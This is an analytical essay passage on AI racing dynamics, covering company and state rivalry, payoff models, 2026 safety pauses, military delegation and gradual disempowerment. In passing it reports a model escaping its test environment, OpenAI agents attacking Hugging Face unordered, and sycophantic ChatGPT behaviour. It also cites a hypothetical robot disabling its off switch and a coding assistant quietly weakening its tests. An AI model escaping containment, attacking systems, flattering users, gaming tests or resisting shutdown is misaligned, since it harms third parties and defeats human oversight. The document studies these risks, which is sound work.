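A small game helps to show when rivalry makes companies reckless. The figures are invented, not estimates. Two firms are racing to build a powerful AI system, and winning is worth 100. Each can be careful or fast. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the probability of catastrophe is 1%. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time and the probability of catastrophe is 5%. If both are fast, each wins half the time again, but the probability of catastrophe is 10%. A firm's expected payoff is

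(1 − p) × w × 100 − p × L,

where p is the probability of catastrophe, w is the firm's chance of winning, and L is the loss from a catastrophe as the firm itself counts it.

| Situation | L = 200 | L = 1,000 | L = 1,000, and one fast firm is as dangerous as two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47.5 each | 39.5 each | 39.5 each |
| Fast firm, careful rival | 66 | 26 | −28 |
| Careful firm, fast rival | 9 | −31 | −82 |
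| Both fast | 25 each | −55 each | −55 each |
| Stable outcome | Both fast | Both careful | Both careful or both fast |

When L is 200, a firm does better by being fast whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival it gets 66 instead of 47.5, and against a fast one 25 instead of 9. So both firms choose to be fast and get 25 each, although each would get 47.5 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When L is 1,000, a firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does. When L is between about 520 and 660, one firm is fast and the other does better by being careful.

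Whether a company races therefore depends largely on how large a loss it counts. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so in purely financial terms a catastrophe that kills millions is hardly worse for them than a bankruptcy. A chief executive who expected to die in the catastrophe would count a larger loss, but one who thought the danger was a tenth of its real size would still race, much as if L were small.

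The reassuring result for L = 1,000 also depends on the assumption that a single careful firm halves the risk. The last column of the table drops that assumption and sets p at 10% whenever either firm is fast. A firm with a fast rival then can't reduce the risk by being careful and only lowers its own chance of winning, so it should be fast too, however large L is. If its rival is careful, it should be careful. Both firms may therefore stay fast or both may stay careful, depending on what each expects the other to do, and a company head who sincerely dreads a catastrophe could still race if they expect their rival to.

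The two versions call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma a promise isn't enough, because each firm gains by breaking it. But if a regulator imposed a fine of more than 18.5 on any firm that went fast, both would choose care. In the last column, each firm would choose care if it had good evidence that the other was being careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, present a more general model with any number of teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

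Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the leading team is ahead by Δ and takes a level of precaution s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore stays back only if s is no more than Δ/e, which is the most precaution the leader can take without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and the maximum enmity of 1, s is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, s rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

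Armstrong and his co-authors find that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on risk-taking than on skill. They also find, to their surprise, that danger rises as teams learn more about each other. In the two-firm game, enmity is at its maximum because the loser gets nothing. If the loser got 70, both firms would choose care even when L is 200. OpenAI made a promise in its 2018 charter that might work this way. If a careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead.

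Both models describe a race that ends and treat precaution only as a disadvantage. Real companies compete repeatedly, can see what their rivals did last time, and sell to customers who may want a safe product. The models are mainly useful for deciding what evidence to look for, such as whether companies take the possibility of a large loss into account and whether they adjust their own caution in response to their rivals'.

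### Promises that depend on rivals

The evidence on the second question is quite direct. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Russell said he believed that the leader of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but could not do so "unilaterally". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell thought competitors would quickly replace any company that tried, and that its investors would remove its leader. This is a second-hand account of what the leaders want, and they have reason to say it whether or not it is true, because being trapped is a good excuse. But the companies have put similar reasoning in writing.

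Anthropic did so the same month. Its earlier safety policy required it to stop training a model that passed a certain level of capability unless it could be confident the model was safe. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the industry-wide list on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the same passage, it concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

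The pledge to delay survives in an appendix, for particular situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it does at least as well.
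- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in its July 2026 version. In it, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, the case that matters most in the game.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) attributes the change not only to competition but also to slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether a model has passed a threshold. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high. The company adds that some safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, may be impossible without help from others. Elsewhere it emphasized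 competition more. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but it did not lower any safeguard it already had, as the Centre for the Governance of AI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, though the research group's first reaction to the change was rather negative. The change is therefore strong evidence that competition weakened a commitment about future models, but weak evidence that it made current models less safe.

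The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, had a related clause under which OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause less alarming, but OpenAI itself would judge whether they were met.

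Shorter safety tests would be better evidence than clauses because they affect systems that people go on to use. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months for earlier models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The report relied on people familiar with a few releases at one company, so it doesn't establish an industry-wide trend, and some later models were held back for months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month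 lead as a result.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two of the leading companies each stopped alone, at least briefly, which neither would have done in a simple prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, in October. The Wall Street Journal attributed that decision to worse results in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

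OpenAI had no agreement with its rivals when it did this. It writes in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies work to comparable standards. The competitive cost is OpenAI's own claim, and the company has an interest in making its caution look like a sacrifice. It also acted after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when another incident would have been very damaging. The pauses therefore show that a company will stop after a visible failure. That would not be enough to reassure Russell, who worries about a first failure that nobody can reverse.

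In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start improving their models more slowly before the next failure, so that safety work could keep up. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones available then. But he wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement.

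He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He called the goal "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of a public letter that the essay links to. A letter can make it easier for the head of a company to slow down without seeming weak, but it doesn't penalize anyone who doesn't slow down.

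Rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already raised a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies at a staff meeting, as Siddiqui reports from Bloomberg. He now promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also backed the essay, but he said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back would do little about recursive self-improvement or tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, since both happen inside the companies.

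At the end of September, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An accord without penalties wouldn't change either firm's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. It could help in the version of the game where firms mainly need to trust each other, if the auditors could catch a company cutting corners.

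Competition law is an obstacle to stronger agreements, because it generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Stronger agreements would also have to include all the leading developers. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it was to get them all to agree.

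On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling for capability and stay below it until they could monitor their models better. One measure he suggested is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a test set. Lower scores are better. Exame points out that companies use different data, and that post-training can make a model more capable without changing its score. OpenAI has started publishing its own scores to encourage a shared measure. If Armstrong and his co-authors are right, publishing scores without agreeing on a ceiling could make the race more dangerous, because companies have the most reason to neglect safety when they know they are nearly level.

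### What slowing down costs

Anthropic took further steps in November, and this time Amodei said that no incident had prompted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation and described what the company was doing in the meantime. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

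Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart.

Critics consider the slowdown Amodei has offered very small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow from 90 km/h to 50, but now thinks the offer is to slow only to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Waiting two weeks for each would then add only twelve weeks.

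The delay is also hard to check. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is finished. Anthropic released new versions of its commercial models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the blog also gives one reason to believe in the delay, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in the document it filed before listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

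Outside evaluators could make such claims easier to check. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Competition makes those secrets valuable, so it also hinders the verification that would make competition safer.

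Amodei's broader defence is that competition can improve safety as well as erode it, in what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023. This is reasonable evidence that companies copy each other's policies, but weaker evidence that their models are safer. A company that stays at the front to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to speed up. Thezvi makes this objection and notes that Amodei accepts that setting an example still works to some extent from second place.

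Russell's prediction about investors has had only a mild test. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, and Amodei kept his job. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports the rise alongside growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates, whom it once counted as allies. The share price is a poor guide to what investors thought of the delay, because anyone who had read the filing already knew about it. A major stock index was also adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. A six-week delay is also far short of disarming, and a real test would be a pause that lasted until a rival had clearly overtaken the company.

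Google may have used a rival's pause to release more models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, but the site is partisan and a weak source. If the report is right, one company's pause did not lead all the others to pause.

Customers give companies a more dependable reason to be careful. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts or its code wants the agent to follow instructions, so some kinds of alignment help sell the product. In the two-firm game, this would shrink the advantage of speed. If a fast firm won 60% of the time against a careful rival, instead of 80%, it would get 47, slightly less than the 47.5 it would get by being careful. Against a fast rival, a firm would get 28 by being careful and 25 by being fast. Both firms would then be careful even when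 L is 200.

But customers can reward only what they notice, and they sometimes like the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. By the company's account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because small trials suggested that users liked it. It began withdrawing the update within days, after public complaints. User approval had helped to cause this fault, although it was obvious enough to be corrected quickly. A coding assistant that quietly weakens the tests it is supposed to pass could keep its customers happy for much longer.

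Customers also have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders, such as the people who run Hugging Face. Legal liability can partly make up for this by making companies pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and Amodei wants new legislation to leave that liability in place. In the game, liability raises L, but only up to what a company is worth, because it can't pay more than that. Liability may also be unenforceable after an existential catastrophe, since there may be nobody left to sue.

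## Races between states

A state that falls behind in AI may expect a rival to coerce or attack it, whereas a company that falls behind loses money. The result is what political scientists call the security dilemma. One state takes steps to make itself safer, a rival can't be sure they are defensive and responds in kind, and both end up less safe even if neither wanted to attack.

AI fits this pattern well, because a model that finds flaws in software helps a government both repair its own networks and break into others'. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could make the same argument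 about American models.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It bases this on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Even if the argument is correct, no court could make a great power such as the United States or China comply, whereas a government can fine a company that neglects safety.

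Military work is also secret. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, points out that when states hide what their AI can do, rivals can't judge their intentions and tend to assume the worst. Secrecy also makes promises hard to verify, since a state that had agreed to stop could carry on in a classified data centre.

### From rivalry to loss of control

A government that fears a rival is pulling ahead could move toward catastrophe by relaxing the rules that slow its own companies and putting their systems into military use before anyone has tested them fully. Its commanders might then let machines make some decisions, because waiting for a person takes time, and the rival might do the same. Once both forces depended on machine speed, whichever side restored human checks first would become slower than its enemy, so neither would see a safe moment to restore them.

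At that point people might be unable to correct the machines even if the machines did nothing to resist. Russell's coffee robot disables its own off switch, but in a military standoff the government itself would keep the system on, because turning off the air defences might invite an attack. A race could therefore lead to loss of control even if premise 2, the claim that a capable machine will override correction, is false. The machines' objectives would still matter. A system scored only on enemy losses and the survival of its own side's forces would have no reason to leave the enemy a way to back down.

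The United States offers good evidence of the early steps. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and Bove reports that the Trump administration tried to scrap most state-level rules. The main federal replacement so far is the voluntary White House accord. In a January 2026 memo on military AI, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". He did not define the phrase, but the statement is hard to read as a call for caution. A month later the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump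 And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

Less is public about China. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

So far, militaries mostly delegate to decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend what to do. A person still decides, at least formally, but Garcia and Liao both expect commanders under pressure to lean on the recommendations. Something similar happened with much simpler technology during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

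The Patriot misidentified its target. It had no objective of its own, and the army could still switch the battery off afterwards. There is no public sign that any state has lost the ability to switch off such a weapon. Liao himself says that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Armed forces also have a strong interest in weapons they can control, since an unreliable weapon endangers its owner first. The later steps of the path are therefore plausible but mostly conjecture.

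### Nuclear command

The argument for delegating decisions to machines looks strongest when people have the least time to decide, and a nuclear missile from a nearby submarine could reach its target in 10 to 15 minutes. But a mistake would also do the most harm when nuclear weapons are involved.

Some invented numbers show why an automatic response would be reckless. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. An early-warning system detects 99.9% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then

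(0.0001 × 0.999) / (0.0001 × 0.999 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%.

About ten alarms in eleven would be false. If AI cut false alarms to a tenth, about half of all alarms would still be false. The system needs a check from somebody with information it lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and correctly reported a false alarm.

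States can also reduce the pressure to launch quickly by keeping submarines that would survive an attack, which lets them wait until they are sure they have been attacked before retaliating. Garcia warns that AI could weaken confidence that the submarines would survive. If better sensors and analysis let a rival find them, their owner would have a reason to launch early, even if it used no AI in its own chain of command. Competition in surveillance may therefore matter as much as whether humans or AI control the decision to launch.

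Governments have found it fairly easy to agree that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said so in November 2024. But a president would still satisfy that rule if he had only four minutes to decide and a machine's high-confidence warning of incoming missiles.

### Whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely rhetoric. He found little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to beat the United States to machines that surpass humans at everything, and warned that talk of a race could bring one about.

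China's official strategies give him some support. Its 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which does sound like a race. But its 2025 "AI Plus" plan is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Bove also notes that China has taken a harder line on regulating AI than the United States. Chinese officials deny that they are racing. People's Daily's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman said in June that AI should not become an arena of confrontation. Her statement is weak evidence, because it is easy to make and suits the side that is behind.

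China's chip purchases are more informative. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that the United States lets Chinese companies buy, but Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it. A government racing to build superintelligence would presumably want every chip it could get. Bessent's explanation was that China is trying to build its own chip supply, which would also make sense for a state preparing for a long contest.

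The American government says it is racing. It called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*, and according to Frudd, Trump told reporters after meeting Xi in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the administration uses to mean AI of any kind, so the remark doesn't show that Washington plans to build superhuman machines.

Export controls are better evidence of a race between states than slogans are. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule to close that gap. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned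 company more than 12 million units of processing performance needs a licence, wherever the data centre is. Processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a tiny fraction of what the largest AI data centres contain.

The same government licenses sales of the H200 to China, which would be odd if officials believed that national survival depended on staying ahead in AI. American policy seems to mix rivalry with commerce. On this record, the two states are clearly competing over chips and military AI, but the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence is weak. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, the danger could remain, because in a security dilemma each side acts on what it fears the other is doing.

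### Whether slowing down would hand over the lead

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. He wanted democracies to deny authoritarian countries chips and use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

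In late September, just after the United States and China announced talks on AI, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. VOA also quotes him as rejecting "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The strength of the argument depends on the size of the lead. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still be ahead, but a country two months ahead has little time to spare. Trump says that America leads "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If they are right, America has room to slow down. However, a lead in chips may not give an equally long lead in models, and a rival that stole a finished model could immediately erase much of the lead in models.

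Amodei had changed his position by September, when his plan for pacing frontier AI development included seeking an agreement with authoritarian states. His prediction that those states would refuse is still untested, because no American government has offered China a mutual slowdown.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if superintelligence would give its owner decisive power over every other state, the race to build it is extremely dangerous. The prospect of that power is a reason to race, but it also gives rivals a reason to attack before the system is finished. A developer in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of the system, and whoever does control it could overthrow their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a problem of trust, as in the version of the two-firm game where one fast firm is as dangerous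 as two. Each state would prefer restraint if it could be confident that the others would also show restraint.

Russell likewise compares the race to one towards the edge of a cliff. The comparison is convincing to anyone who accepts that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably escape control, but neither government has acted as though it accepts this. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" to watch, and someone who believes that has no reason to accept Russell's comparison.

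### Threats of sabotage

Fear of sabotage might restrain states that do not trust each other, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They predict that states will sabotage any rival project that looks close to giving one country dominance, first by hacking and, in the extreme, by striking data centres. If every government expects this, all should be deterred from seeking dominance through AI.

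Nothing in the public record shows the United States or China sabotaging the other's AI projects or threatening to. The United States has relied on export controls, which slow a rival without attacking it. Threatening sabotage is also only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to punish an attack that everybody would see, but a saboteur has to act before the event it fears, using intelligence about a secret project. It may start a war needlessly if it overestimates how close the rival is, and its threat fails if it underestimates this.

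Misaligned systems would make such threats more dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no one had ordered them to. If the victim had been a Chinese AI company, the Chinese government might reasonably have taken the attack for sabotage by the US government. Even if deterrence worked, it would only delay superintelligence. VOA reports that Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a machine a thousand times smarter than they are.

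### The dialogue since September

A direct line between the two governments could prevent that kind of mistake, and they have agreed to create one. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks at the presidents' summit later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China was more reserved. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that it was willing to continue the exchanges but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI.

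In November Bessent described the aims in more detail. Each side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious AI incidents, and he expected the two to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). These aims are modest, but a shared test for dangerous behaviour would help address misalignment even if neither side slowed down.

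Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule was due to take effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi said only that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

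Bessent said explicitly that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that America had to stay ahead. So the talks may make an accidental war less likely, but they don't yet limit how fast either country builds more capable systems. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Wider efforts have made no more progress. Garcia reports that 165 states voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024, with two against, and that more than 50 have endorsed a political declaration on its responsible use. Neither penalizes states that ignore it.

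### What nuclear arms control suggests

Vague statements have sometimes come before serious agreements. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. New START, the last treaty in the series, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

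The statement alone guarantees nothing. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated the 1985 wording in Shenzhen, nine months after New START had expired (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). This time they announced no treaty negotiations or timetable. China has long refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than America's or Russia's (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China could make the same objection to a ceiling on AI, which would preserve America's lead.

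The clearest difference between AI and missiles is that limits on AI are harder to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a trained model is a file that is easy to copy, and a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a weapon or serving a chatbot. Giving up AI would also mean losing income, which is not true of missiles.

Chips are easier to count than models. Under the November rule, data centres are already expected to check who their customers are and how much processing they use, and a treaty could adopt the same checks and the same measure of processing. But a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable systems as methods improved. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of 100 units would allow in three years what takes 2,700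 today, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

If Russell is right, cheating on an AI agreement would also be more dangerous for the cheater than cheating on a missile treaty. A state that secretly builds missiles gains an advantage at little risk from the missiles themselves, but one that secretly built an uncontrollable AI would be among its first victims. A state would therefore have a selfish reason to keep to the limit even if it suspected the other side of cheating.

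## Gradual enfeeblement of people

In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", people live underground in separate rooms, and one vast Machine feeds them, plays them music and connects them to each other. They spend their days giving and hearing lectures. Nobody understands the whole Machine any more. When it begins to fail, they complain about the music and the bathwater, get used to each new fault, and die when it stops.

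Russell uses E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" to illustrate enfeeblement. In the story, a machine serves people obediently until it breaks, and by then they can no longer repair it or live without it. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell calls a future in which humanity has lost its purpose a disaster, and mentions it alongside nuclear war and climate change.

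### Knowledge that each generation has to learn

Russell suspects that if machines ran civilisation, the human culture of learning could decay very quickly unless people took steps to protect it. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, which is roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived. He thinks they did it because everything would otherwise have fallen apart. Schools, grades and Nobel prizes reward learning, but in his view they exist mostly because learning was useful. He told CNN that the film *WALL-E*, in which robots run the spaceships and the passengers have no reason to learn how, exaggerates a tendency that already exists.

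People don't always stop learning a skill when a machine does it better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, yet millions of people still study chess. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the quality of play rose after AI surpassed humans. But professional Go players still compete against each other for money and status, and few people would learn a skill such as sewage treatment for enjoyment.

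### Why obedient machines could cause it

Russell expects a well-designed machine to withhold help at times, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But people could choose a different machine. Exertion is tiring, so they may prefer one that is, as Russell puts it, "just a little more helpful", and competition gives companies a reason to sell it to them. The next version can then be slightly more helpful again.

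Someone could make this choice every year and still regret it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an assistant that does all of a person's work, instead of leaving her some practice, saves her effort worth 5 this year, but she loses ability worth 1 in each of the next ten years. The total over her life is 5 − 10 = −5. If she counts anything after this year at only 40% of its value, the assistant looks worth 5 − 0.4 × 10 = +1 today, so she takes it. If she had to decide a year in advance, she would count both the benefit and the loss at 40%, get 0.4 × (5 − 10) = −2, and refuse. A machine that obeys her each year gives her what she wants at the time but leaves her worse off by her own earlier judgement.

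Gradual enfeeblement is misalignment if "what people care about" includes their long-term interests. A company might score an assistant on whether users are satisfied with today's answer. That objective leaves out their ability to manage without the assistant in ten years, just as Midas's wish left out his food. Russell's definition covers long-term interests, because he defines preferences over complete futures and says people do not want to be enfeebled in the long run. On his account, a machine that enfeebled people would serve them badly even if it obeyed every order.

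The argument that enfeeblement is a form of misalignment is weaker for someone who has thought carefully about losing a skill and still prefers ease. If a retired accountant never wants to add up another column of figures, a machine that does it for her is fully aligned with her. Calling her loss of skill misalignment would mean replacing her values with somebody else's.

### Skill, dependence and influence

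People often treat three different losses as one. The first is loss of skill, as when a doctor becomes worse at finding a tumour without software. The second is dependence on a system that people could still replace. A city depends completely on its water supply, for example, but it can replace the company that runs it. The third and most serious is loss of influence over institutions, when governments and companies no longer have to take account of what people want.

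These losses can occur separately. Most people can no longer make fire without matches, but they have lost no political power as a result. A shareholder who understands nothing about a company can still help to remove its directors. Conversely, a highly skilled workforce could lose its influence if employers stopped needing it. Loss of skill becomes dangerous dependence when too few people can still repair or replace the system, as in Forster's story. Evidence that doctors or students lose a skill is therefore not enough to show that humanity is losing control.

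### Institutions that no longer need people

The best-known account of how people could lose their influence is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so a government that loses their cooperation may fall. Cultures need people to pass them on, and a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them.

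AI could remove each of these needs. If it did most of the work, companies could prosper while paying few workers. A state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and, like some states that live on oil revenue, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI systems also produced most writing, music and conversation, ideas could spread even when they were bad for the people who absorbed them.

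People normally use one institution to correct another, for example by voting for a government that taxes companies more heavily. Kulveit and colleagues think this would become harder as the three changes reinforced each other. Companies enriched by AI could lobby the state and pay for media that favoured replacing more people, and the state would have fewer reasons to resist. In this account, the process could end in extinction even if no AI system sought power, because people need land, food and energy that an economy run without regard for them might use for something else.

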